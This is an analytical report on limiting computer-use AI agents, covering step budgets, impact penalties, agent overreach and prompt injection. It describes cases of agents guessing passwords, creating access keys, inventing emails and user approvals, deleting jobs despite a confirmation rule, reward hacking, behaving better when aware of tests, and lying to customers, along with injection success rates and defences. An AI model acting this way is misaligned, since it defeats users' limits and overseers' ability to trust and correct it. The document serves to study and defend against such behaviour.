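$H(T)$ describes the worst case and leaves out how likely it is, and likelihood is where step limits do the most good. Suppose that an agent makes a serious mistake on one step in 10,000, an invented rate, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one in a run of $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^T$$

or 4.9% for 500 steps and 0.5% for 50. A company that runs a thousand such tasks a day would go from about 49 runs with a serious mistake to about five, a large improvement, even though each of those five could be as bad as before.

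Fewer steps also leave less room for trial and error. An agent guessing a random four-digit code has a 1% chance of finding it in 100 different attempts. But a step limit restricts guessing only if each guess uses a step. If shell commands don't count toward the limit, as in Yu and colleagues' budget, a single script could try all 10,000 codes, unless the program being attacked locks after a few failures.

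Yu and colleagues also limit repetition directly. If a desktop action fails six times in exactly the same way, their harness blocks the next identical attempt. This should stop an agent stuck in a loop, but they acknowledge that it misses an agent that makes the same mistake with slightly different inputs.

A slow agent gives people time to step in. The *OSWorld 2.0* harness waits three seconds after each action, so a person watching the screen would have at least six seconds between the click on the folder and the key press that confirms its deletion. A total cap doesn't provide this time, since an agent allowed 100 steps can take the first three as fast as the machine allows. The pause doesn't help if the user is away from the screen.

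A cap can cause damage by stopping the agent partway through a change, for example when it has converted half of a shop's prices to a new currency. Yu and colleagues therefore show the model before every call how much of its budget is left, so that it can save its work in time. With their full harness, 2 of 93 tasks involving several applications reached the cap, compared with 7 when the model got no budget notices or other reminders and saw only the latest screenshot. Because the test changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much the budget notices contributed.

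### Twelve dollars for a scrollbar

In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes in detail what a coding agent did with a small task and a modest amount of computing. The agent, Claude Fable 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had a terminal but no tool for moving the mouse or pressing keys in other programs.

In June 2026 Willison was working on Datasette Agent, a chat tool for asking questions about data, when he noticed a horizontal scrollbar in a text box that shouldn't have had one. He gave Claude a screenshot and a one-line request to look at the project's dependencies (the other software it relies on) and help figure out why the scrollbar was there, and then left the computer.

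When he came back a few minutes later, a window opened in his own copy of Firefox and navigated to the dialog with the scrollbar. Later, a Safari window opened. Claude had worked out how to run the application on his machine and had tried to reproduce the fault in automated test browsers. When that failed, it wrote a test page and switched to the real browsers.

Claude needed a picture of the browser window to see the result. It first tried a scripting tool, but macOS blocked it because the tool lacked permission to control other programs. Claude then wrote a Python script that searched the open windows for Safari's by title and got its ID number, so that the Mac's ordinary screenshot command could capture the window.

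The text box appears only after a click or a keyboard shortcut, and Claude could send neither. So it edited the templates Datasette uses to build its pages, adding code that simulated the shortcut 1.2 seconds after the page opened. It also needed measurements of the text box, so it wrote a small web server, ran it on Willison's computer and added more code to the template to send the measurements there. The server's code doesn't set a time for the server to stop.

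Partway through, a safeguard switched the session from Fable 5 to Claude Opus, which continued with the same tricks. Opus soon found and tested a two-line fix in CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The session produced 68,606 output tokens and would have cost about $12.11 at API prices, although Willison was paying a flat $100 a month.

Nothing went wrong, and Willison watched with fascination as well as alarm. He concluded that a coding agent can do anything its user can do at a terminal, and that he needed to lock this one down. A spending limit of 20 dollars would have allowed the whole session. A limit of five dollars might have ended it before the fix, possibly with the edited templates still in place. Claude had also switched on a scrollbar setting in the test version of Chrome and later switched it off, and a stop between those two changes would have left it on.

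The case is a problem for the idea that tight budgets remove unwanted activity, because everything Claude did, however roundabout, served the task. A budget penalises such a detour only if the agent knows a way that takes fewer steps or less time or money. Even then, the penalty depends only on the steps, time or money the detour uses, regardless of what the agent accesses or changes along the way. An agent limited to clicks and keystrokes would have needed other, probably slower, methods, unless it could open a terminal on the desktop and use the same ones as Claude.

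### The same budget with a better model

A better model doesn't change $R(T)$, because the same actions on the same machine lead to the same states, but it can find and deliberately reach more of them. *OSWorld 2.0* provides fairly direct evidence, since the best strict score roughly doubled between June and September 2026 under the same 500-step cap.

A better harness can also raise a model's score under the same step limit. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified in Anthropic's own agent and 93.5% in Yu and colleagues' harness, both with a nominal budget of 100 steps. Some of the gain may come from shell commands that don't count toward the budget in Yu and colleagues' harness.

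METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the longer trend with a measure called the time horizon. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, this is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent should complete with a given reliability, often 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Doubling at that rate for a year gives

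$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

However, a horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and a model may spend more steps and tokens on a longer task. A METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), comes closer to testing a fixed budget. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result. The pilot covered one task and a person was involved throughout, so the exact ratio may not carry over to agents working alone.

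Progress in office work may also be slower than in software. *OSWorld 2.0* found that 44% of the tasks a skilled person could do in under half an hour were still hard for agents, partly because of obstacles such as pop-ups that move before the agent can click on them. It concluded that trends in time horizons transfer only partly to general computer use. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) notes that most of the human completion times in METR's new set of tasks are estimates. It also reports that the investor Ramez Naam calculated horizons on real-world tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, using the companies' own data and requiring the agent to succeed 80% of the time.

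Nine minutes is enough time for an agent to delete a folder or send a document to the wrong person, since a human can do either in less than one. Agents have long been capable of simple harms like these. Better models matter more for harms that take ingenuity, such as finding a way around a refused permission. Because a better model can do more in the same number of steps, upgrading the model while leaving the cap at 100 steps has much the same effect as raising the cap.

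### Charging the agent for side effects

If limits on resources leave effects open, a developer could try to make the system itself care about its effects. The formula for Drexler's argument had a term for this, $\mu E$, a charge for unintended effects on people, but gave no way to calculate it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to define such a charge for very powerful systems. One of their examples is an AI told to filter spam from an email account, which could satisfy the goal by shutting down the internet. Listing everything such a system mustn't do is hopeless, so they proposed penalising it for changing the world much at all:

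$$U = u - \mu I$$

$u$ is the reward for the task, $I$ is the system's impact, and $\mu$ sets how much impact matters. The source's symbol for the penalty is $R$. The reward $u$ has a maximum that is fairly easy to approach, so the system can't justify an enormous impact with an enormous success.

Impact needs a baseline, and they chose the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. In one version, developers describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Writing $X$ for the AI being switched on and $V_w$ for the values of all these facts in a possible world $w$, the penalty is

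$$I = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

This is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. The hope is that no system could seize great power without changing some of these facts.

The first difficulty is that every action changes the future somehow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast and so tips a very close election. They think this should count as low impact because nobody could have predicted the effect on the election, which is why the formula compares probabilities instead of actual outcomes.

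Choosing $\mu$ is harder. Developers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But after many reductions with no effect, the next one might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe value, since even the news that the AI had acted could change the world noticeably.

A useful system also has to have some impact. The shop, for example, wants its customer to get 30 dollars. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the system's intended output from the penalty, but warn that the penalty then gives no protection against harm from that output. If an AI only sends one written answer, people could at least inspect it. A computer-use agent's output is its clicks and keystrokes, so exempting them would exempt nearly everything it does.

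Because the AI calculates the penalty for its own impact, it might find a loophole or alter the part of itself that makes the estimate. Many systems that each have a low impact could also have a large impact together, which is a realistic worry when thousands of offices use the same model. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, found serious problems in "not only implementing low-impactedness, but even defining it."

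The scale is also too large for most desktop accidents. A document sent to the wrong address can cause somebody serious trouble without affecting the Shanghai stock exchange. *OSWorld 2.0* uses a cruder method that suits these accidents better, checking some tasks for particular side effects such as a leaked key. Somebody has to write those checks for each task, so they catch only the side effects that person anticipated.

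## How often agents go beyond a narrow task

An agent that could do a great deal of damage through a shop's admin console won't necessarily do so often. An agent overreaches when it takes an action that its assigned task didn't authorise and no attacker prompted. Suppose the shop's agent tries to refund 30 dollars for the cracked lamp and the refund page won't load. It could stop and tell the owner, or it could create a key for the shop's API, which the owner never asked for, and use it to make the refund.

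### Desktop tasks with no proper solution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. For one of the tests, Anthropic altered simulated computers so that the intended way of doing each task no longer worked. It then measured how often the model got round the problem by acting outside the task's instructions without asking anyone, which Anthropic calls over-eagerness. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) encouraged this behaviour in some runs and discouraged it in others.

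Opus 4.6 frequently worked around the obstacles, and did so more often than earlier Claude models. When it was asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote and sent one with invented contents. When it was asked to tag an issue (a logged bug or request) in a code repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag. When a web page was broken, it frequently ran code or used an API that the site had exposed by mistake, although it was instructed to use only the GUI.

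The invented email is probably the worst of these for a user, because the recipient can't tell that it is made up. The broken web pages are more relevant to whether an agent's actions can be limited. Opus 4.6 often ignored the instruction to stay within the GUI when the buttons didn't work, so a developer who gives that instruction may not keep an agent to what the buttons and menus offer.

Prompts that discouraged workarounds had worked on earlier models, but Opus 4.6 kept finding workarounds anyway. Each computer also contained an obviously unwanted shortcut, such as someone else's credentials for getting past a login page, and Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take it. The increase was instead in less flagrant workarounds, which a model could more easily mistake for helpful behavior.

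Anthropic repeated the test later that month on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. By default, Sonnet 4.6 was even more over-eager than Opus 4.6, but a system prompt discouraging this behaviour easily reduced it. The table compares these results with a similar test on coding problems that have no legitimate solution, where the model can either give up or cheat, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The second coding column shows how often it cheated when the prompt asked it to report impossible tasks.

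| Model | Cheated on impossible coding tasks | Cheated despite the warning | Workarounds on impossible desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% | Fewer than Opus 4.6, and a discouraging prompt helped |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% | Frequent, even with a discouraging prompt |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 28% | More frequent still, but a discouraging prompt helped |

Opus 4.6 behaved better than Opus 4.5 on the coding test but worse on the desktop. Good results in a code editor are therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a mail program.

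### What later system cards measured

The system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September) have no section on the impossible desktop tasks. Most evidence about later models comes from broader tests, so it is harder to tell whether this behaviour improved.

In an automated audit of Opus 5, Anthropic had AI investigators set up about 3,200 sessions from some 1,600 scenarios, and another model scored the results. Some sessions used a real Linux desktop in a sandbox. The audit's measure of "reckless tool-use" is close to overreach, since it covers consequential actions that go beyond the user's request and may be hard to reverse. Opus 5 did this significantly less than earlier models. But it ignored explicit constraints about as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and slightly more often than Mythos 5.

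In one session, a user asked Opus 5 to clean up a batch of computing jobs. A system reminder then required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn before any deletion. Opus 5 noted in its reasoning that the user had made the request in the previous turn, decided the request counted as confirmation anyway, and deleted 120 jobs.

Anthropic found a similar case when it monitored its own staff's use of a near-final version of Opus 5. The model couldn't open a web page with the tool provided. Its instructions were to tell the user and not to fetch the page by another method. It mentioned the rule in its reasoning, argued that a literal reading would be absurd, then fetched the page another way and didn't tell the user. In both cases the model had read the limit and found a reason not to follow it, so making the instruction easier to notice would probably not have helped.

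Overreach can also be much milder. In training, Opus 5 often added unrequested fixes, tests and files to coding projects. When one user asked only how some code worked, Opus 5 found and fixed a bug in it and wrote six new tests. It told the user what it had done and offered to undo it. But some people who tried the model before release complained that it did less than they had asked.

### Agents at a login screen

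Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic trained this model partly with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that succeed. During training, Anthropic found that a small fraction of the desktop tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a username or password. The model could get past the screen and earn the reward by guessing a common password. In more extreme cases, it created new access keys to get around the login.

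Anthropic then tested its models at login screens on other simulated computers, where training hadn't rewarded guessing. All its production models tried to get in without authorisation in every run, usually by guessing credentials. Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs. On a separate set of new desktop tasks, it engaged in reward hacking about 15% of the time, meaning that it pursued the reward by means the developers didn't intend. Examples from training included searching for files with the answers and tampering with the simulated computer.

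Older models behaved the same way, so the latest round of training can't be the only cause. Earlier rounds may have contained similar tasks, or the models may have picked up the behavior elsewhere. This behavior is a serious problem for anyone who gives an agent a narrow task and expects it to stop when its access is blocked.

It also bears on Drexler's argument that optimisation tends to remove activity a task doesn't need, because here optimisation made the unwanted behaviour more likely. A training task that rewards only completion sets $\mu$, the weight on unintended effects, to zero. A penalty on computing would hardly discourage guessing a password either, since guessing takes only a few keystrokes.

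Anthropic audited all the desktop environments in its training mix and found that around half rewarded hacking or gave the model an accessible way to do it. It removed the flawed ones from future training until it could improve them, and added tasks meant to discourage hacking. Its staff had tested new environments for such flaws, but partly with older, less capable models that couldn't find some of the hacks. These changes came too late for Fable 5.1, so any benefit should show up in later models.

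In the broader audit, which had grown to about 4,100 sessions, Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less than previous models, but it was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass a required human approval. It was also less likely than Opus 5 to explore its permissions without a task-related reason, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model is too eager to finish its work and isn't seeking control for its own sake.

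Together, the cards suggest that newer Claude models are generally less reckless. They don't show that the models have become better at stopping when a desktop task is blocked, and the login test is a good reason to doubt that they have.

### How 100% and 0.01% can both be right

Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use found far lower rates than these tests did. It detected Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs). In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation of approval that the user had never written.

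The gap is mostly a matter of what each test counts. If $O$ means that the agent overreaches during a run and $B$ means that something blocks the task, then

$$P(O) = P(B)\,P(O \mid B) + P(\neg B)\,P(O \mid \neg B)$$

The login test measures $P(O \mid B)$ for one kind of obstacle, while everyday monitoring measures something closer to $P(O)$. As a hypothetical example, suppose one run in 200 meets an unexpected login screen and the agent always tries to get past it. Then $P(O)$ is 0.5% even if the agent behaves perfectly in every other run. A company running a thousand tasks a day would see about five such attempts daily.

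Anthropic's training records show the same effect. An automated classifier checked episodes for clear cases of a model using or seeking credentials it shouldn't have. It flagged Mythos 5.1 in 0.43% of episodes across the full training mix, which included newer environments. On a fixed set of older environments, it flagged every model in fewer than 0.01% of episodes and Mythos 5.1 in none. Someone who saw only the older set could reasonably have concluded that the problem was solved.

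A rate per completion also makes circumventions look rarer than a rate per run does. If each of 300 completions in a long run independently had a 0.01% chance of containing a circumvention, the chance of at least one would be about 3%. The true figure is probably lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and circumventions are likely to cluster in the same runs.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this in an early version of Opus 4.6. Shown two conversations, one from a test and one from real use, the model identified the test 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic thought this awareness might make concerning behaviour modestly rarer in its own tests.

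Measured cheating rates can depend on whether a model is told it is being tested, and this problem has grown with newer models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less than its predecessors on a benchmark of tasks with planted shortcuts, averaging about 10% compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But in one of the few environments where Fable 5.2 still cheated often, adding a line that described the environment as part of a behaviour benchmark cut its rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

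These findings come from a couple of days' work on tasks outside the desktop, and peralice calls them very tentative. Some of the apparent honesty was also misleading, because Fable 5.2 sometimes misdescribed what its own code did. A low score from a model like this could mean that it overreaches less in general or only when it suspects a test.

Results from Anthropic's own interpretability tools, which look for traces of a model's reasoning in its internal activity, support this. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) discusses these results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.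 Until somebody measures this, the audit's good scores for recent models deserve somewhat less trust.

### OpenAI's models

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the agent didn't stay within the scope of its tasks, according to *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026). The problem was presumably serious, because OpenAI held the model back despite heavy competitive pressure.

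OpenAI's published tests are organised differently from Anthropic's. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and automatic reviews, and of how it behaves in realistic work environments. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on whether GPT-6.2 Astra is deceptive about blockers, meaning obstacles that stop work. The two companies' tests don't share a measure of overreach on the desktop, so they can't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents are more likely to exceed a narrow task.

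AISI told several OpenAI models to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, a task that permits attacks on some systems but not others. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attack activity more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack targets software or services that the real target relies on.

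Language models simulated every system in these tests, so nothing real was at risk. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks, so the results show what the model attempted rather than what customers would see. In these security tests, the model had already been told to attack something, and the rates may be quite different for tasks like filing expense claims. But AISI ran the tests after several real incidents in which AI systems had gone beyond their assigned evaluations, sometimes by attacking real targets. More capable models aren't necessarily better at staying within a task.

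### Benchmarks from outside the companies

*Just Do It!? Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness* (Shayegani et al., 2025) introduced BLIND-ACT, the best-known academic benchmark for measuring how often desktop agents go beyond a narrow task. It tests for blind goal-directedness, which means pursuing the user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. The benchmark has 90 tasks built on OSWorld. In some, the agent has to notice something in the context that makes the request a bad idea. Others are ambiguous or have contradictory or impossible goals.

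Across nine models, agents showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of tasks on average. Prompts that urged caution reduced the behaviour, but it remained a substantial problem. The models date from 2025, and the researchers chose tasks to bring the behaviour out, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it happens in an ordinary office. The figure also covers more than overreach, because an agent that follows a foolish instruction exactly may be blindly goal-directed while doing only what its user authorised.

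Other desktop benchmarks are harder to use as measures of overreach. RiOSWorld's 492 tasks include harmful user requests and hazards such as phishing pages, so an unsafe result may reflect misuse or an attack. Ding and colleagues' benchmark, OS-BLIND, gives agents harmless instructions, but some of the harm comes from threats in the agent's surroundings and some from how the agent does the task, and only the second kind counts as overreach.

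### One sentence about scope

Agents also overreach without a GUI. *Overeager Coding Agents* tested Claude Code on ordinary tasks. The rate of overreach was 0.0% when the prompt stated the scope of the work and 17.1% when that statement was removed.

This is encouraging because developers can easily add such a sentence. For the shop, it might be "Refund 30 dollars on the lamp order and change nothing else." But people who delegate a job rarely list everything they don't want, so the higher figure may be closer to ordinary use. The sentence might also have revealed to the model what was being tested, in which case it would work less well in practice.

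Desktop results suggest that prompt instructions don't reliably keep every model within its task. A prompt discouraging overreach worked well on Sonnet 4.6 but didn't stop Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month. An explicit rule about confirmation didn't stop Opus 5 from deleting the 120 jobs.

The wording of a prompt can also make this behaviour worse. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending machine business. It told the model to do what it took to maximise profits, with its bank balance after a year as the only measure of success. Opus 4.6 arranged prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds. In its reasoning about one promised refund of $3.50, it considered not paying, since "every dollar counts." Sonnet 4.6 was about as aggressive in the same simulation but didn't deliberately lie to customers about refunds. Anthropic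 advised developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when telling it to focus entirely on one narrow measure of success. This is a problem for the idea of a bounded service, which is supposed to be safe partly because its measure of success is narrow.

An outside tester put Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files outside the sandbox that it wasn't supposed to see. It didn't hide this or change anything, and it went on with its task. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but concluded from it that models without proper instructions about a task's boundaries will use all their tools in "expansive and sometimes surprising ways." Willison's hunt for a stray scrollbar was similar.

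### Is the interface to blame?

Several findings suggest that models behave worse in a GUI than in text. In a small pilot, Anthropic gave its AI auditor a simulated desktop and found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text. For example, Opus 4.6 helped with an accounting spreadsheet for what was strongly implied to be a violent criminal gang. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, was "likely less effective in GUI settings." Opus 4.5, an earlier model, gave similar results.

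This finding is about whether a model helps a user who wants something harmful, which is a different failure from overreach. Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.6 provide broader evidence. On the desktop, the model completed simple spreadsheet tasks for criminal enterprises that it would refuse in text. It also refused some harmless requests for poor reasons, such as declining to help with a company's password-protected personnel files even though the user had supplied the password. Clearly excessive over-eagerness was also more common in the GUI. This erratic behavior fits the idea that the model's training carries over imperfectly to graphical interfaces.

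A GUI could plausibly also increase overreach for two reasons. A desktop offers more ways round an obstacle, even without a terminal. Training agents to use a desktop is also harder. Anthropic explains that the AI systems that monitor training often can't tell whether an unusual action on a complicated desktop is cheating or a legitimate way to do the task. If the monitors miss cheating and the task succeeds, training rewards the cheating.

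But the interface can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 responded very differently to a discouraging prompt in the same desktop test, so that difference must come from the models. Much of the overreach in Anthropic's monitoring, including the invented approval, happened in text. When Anthropic monitored Sonnet 4.6's coding work before release, it found that the model sometimes searched for authentication tokens, which work like temporary passwords, when asked only to fetch Slack messages.

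A fair comparison would give one model the same blocked task through a screen and through functions, with the same account and permissions. None of these studies does that. The impossible coding tasks come closest, but they measure cheating on a programming problem, while the desktop tasks measure unauthorised workarounds. From this evidence, I think the tendency to finish a task by any means comes mainly from training and that a GUI makes it worse, though nobody has measured by how much.

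### Low rates with wide access

Even a perfect measurement of how often agents overreach would not show how much harm they could do, because that also depends on what their accounts allow. Suppose two agents each meet a thousand blocked tasks. One works around the block in 200 of them, but its account can only view orders, so the worst it can do is disclose them. The other does so only once, but it has the shop owner's full rights and could delete all the shop's records.

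Testing also has trouble ruling out rare events. If an agent completes $n$ independent runs without overreaching, the highest true rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An agent can complete 300 runs without an incident and still have an incident rate of 1%, which would mean ten incidents a day for a company that runs a thousand tasks a day. Anthropic acknowledged that its audit of Opus 4.6, which used around 100,000 queries, was far smaller than real use and was certain to miss some very rare failures.

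The formula also assumes that the test runs resemble the agent's later work and that the agent stays the same. If a shop changes its console, the agent may face an obstacle that no test included. After a model upgrade, the new agent may also find routes that the old one missed, as happened in Anthropic's training environments.

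## Text on the screen that changes the task

Suppose the shop's owner tells the agent to refund 30 dollars for the cracked lamp. To make the refund, the agent has to read the customer's complaint, and the customer can write anything there, including a request for the agent to do something the owner never wanted. If the agent obeys, the customer has replaced the owner's task, and the original task no longer limits what the agent does, however narrow it was.

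A prompt injection is text planted in content the agent reads, meant to make it follow someone other than its user. Unlike overreach, it involves an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and may forward the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a particular victim.

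### Instructions and data in the same picture

Databases once had a similar problem, since a customer could type SQL into a box meant for a name and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the text could never run as a command. A language model has no such separation. A harness can label the user's request and a web page differently, but the model processes both, and the labels can't guarantee that it will ignore instructions on the page.

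Screenshots make it harder to mark text as untrusted. If the shop's agent called a function to look up an order, the reply could put the amount in one field and the customer's message in another, and a program could mark the message as untrusted. In a screenshot of the console, the shop's own buttons and the customer's words are all pixels in one image. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to reusing defences built for agents that call functions, because those defences start by attaching a trust label to each piece of data.

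An attacker can also leave text in a very large number of places. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) lists web pages, PDFs, chat threads, text inside images and even labels in trustworthy-looking parts of an interface. It attributes the weakness to agents that don't track where text came from and trust too much of what they read. Filtering the agent's final answer doesn't help, because the agent has already taken the harmful actions by then.

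Telling the agent to ignore every instruction on the screen would be safe but would make it much less useful. In the expense claim task from *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent has to follow a tutorial in a PDF and react to a new email that changes the task halfway through. An agent that ignored these instructions would fail. The agent must therefore judge which on-screen instructions its user would want it to follow, and an attacker can write text that looks like one of them.

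### What one success is worth

Suppose two agents read the same complaint, which contains a planted line. The first can only call the capped refund function, up to ten times, so the shop loses at most 500 dollars whatever the line asks for.

The second agent makes refunds in the owner's signed-in browser. The same line could get it to send out the customer list or change the bank account that receives the shop's revenue. Both agents may be equally easy to fool, but the second has the owner's ambient authority. Similarly, Anthropic notes that an attacker who gains influence over a browser agent can use it to open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

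The worst case also matters more when there is an attacker. An agent's honest mistakes are usually fairly harmless, but someone who plants an instruction can choose the most damaging effect within the agent's reach. If 10,000 hostile complaints each have a 0.07% chance of working, about seven will work. Seven successes against the capped agent would cost the shop at most 3,500 dollars, while a single success against the other agent could expose every customer's address.

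### Success rates in code, on desktops and in browsers

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives rates for several surfaces, or kinds of environment in which an agent works. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks by trying them on models. For the browser test, Anthropic reused attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

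The added safeguards are probes and a classifier. The probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. The classifier, added in auto mode, blocks dangerous actions before they run, so an attack has to get past both.

| Surface | Attacker | Tries per scenario | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
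| Coding | Adaptive, trained on these scenarios against earlier Claude models | 200 | 9.26% of tries, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 (probes) |
| Coding | Stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 (probes) |
| Computer use | Adaptive, optimised against these scenarios | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 (probes) |
| Browser use | Fixed attacks from tests on Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 (auto mode) |

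The 0.07% for computer use is two successes in 2,800 tries, and the probes made no difference to it. This is a very good result against an attacker who had practised on the same scenarios. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, since a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is configured and risks detection with every try.

The high attack success rates in coding come mostly from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic's safety classifiers detect a request that might involve hacking, they pass it to Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1. With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on a request it answered. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the browser test, 20 of the 29 successful attacks also worked on Opus 4.8. The safeguard against hacking therefore sent requests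 to a model that is easier to hijack. This makes little difference to users, because the fallback is part of the product.

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks, chosen because they had worked on several models. Its results reverse the order in the table, so the table alone doesn't establish that a desktop is safer than a code editor. Attackers given 15 tries against Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in GUI computer use, 0.3% in coding and never when the agent called functions. The gap was far wider for Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. VentureBeat reported from the model's February card that attackers failed in all 200 tries in a coding environment. On a GUI without safeguards, they succeeded 17.8% of the time with one try and 78.6% of the time within 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-try rate only to 57.1%.

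Models have improved since then. In Anthropic's browser tests in July, attacks on models without safeguards succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reported, but warned that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Other companies' models did considerably worse on Gray Swan's benchmark. Attacks succeeded within 15 tries 9.2% of the time against the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1 across all surfaces.

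A success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model. In July, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 in coding. In September, with answers from the fallback model included, the same test gave 2.68%, and the stronger version of Shade reached 90.93%. The fallback can't explain all of that rise, because the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. The July figure therefore greatly underestimated what a better attacker could do.

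This is also a reason to be careful with the browser result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) based its headline on a similar score of zero in July, but also mentions OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. The attacks in that row of the table didn't adapt to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode, so they can't show how well either would resist an attacker who had practised on it.

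### Planning before looking

All these tests let the model read the hostile text and then measure how well it resists. Some researchers instead want to fix the agent's plan before it reads anything hostile. An earlier design called CaMeL does this for agents that call functions. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted content and only answers the program's queries about it. Text planted in that content can corrupt an answer but can't add a step to the program.

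Computer-use agents don't fit this design easily, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having a planner write the whole plan before the first screenshot, with branches for the different screens the agent might meet. For the lamp, the plan might be to open the order, check whether the console lists it as delivered, refund 30 dollars if it does, and otherwise stop and tell the owner.

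A separate perception model then reads the screen as the plan runs and supplies the values the plan needs, such as the position of a button or the status of the order. The agent follows whichever branch matches. The complaint can contain any instruction, but the planner never receives it. If the plan has no step for sending email, the agent cannot carry out a planted request to email the customer list.

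Foerster and colleagues describe an attack that this still allows, which they call Branch Steering. An attacker who can change what the screen shows may be able to send the agent down the wrong branch of its plan. The agent breaks no rule by taking that branch, because it is part of the plan. In the shop, a fake delivery notice could lead the agent to refund a lamp that is still in the warehouse. The attacker can choose only among branches that the planner wrote, which is a large improvement on choosing anything the owner's account can do. But if one of those branches refunds the full 900 dollars, the attacker could still get that money.

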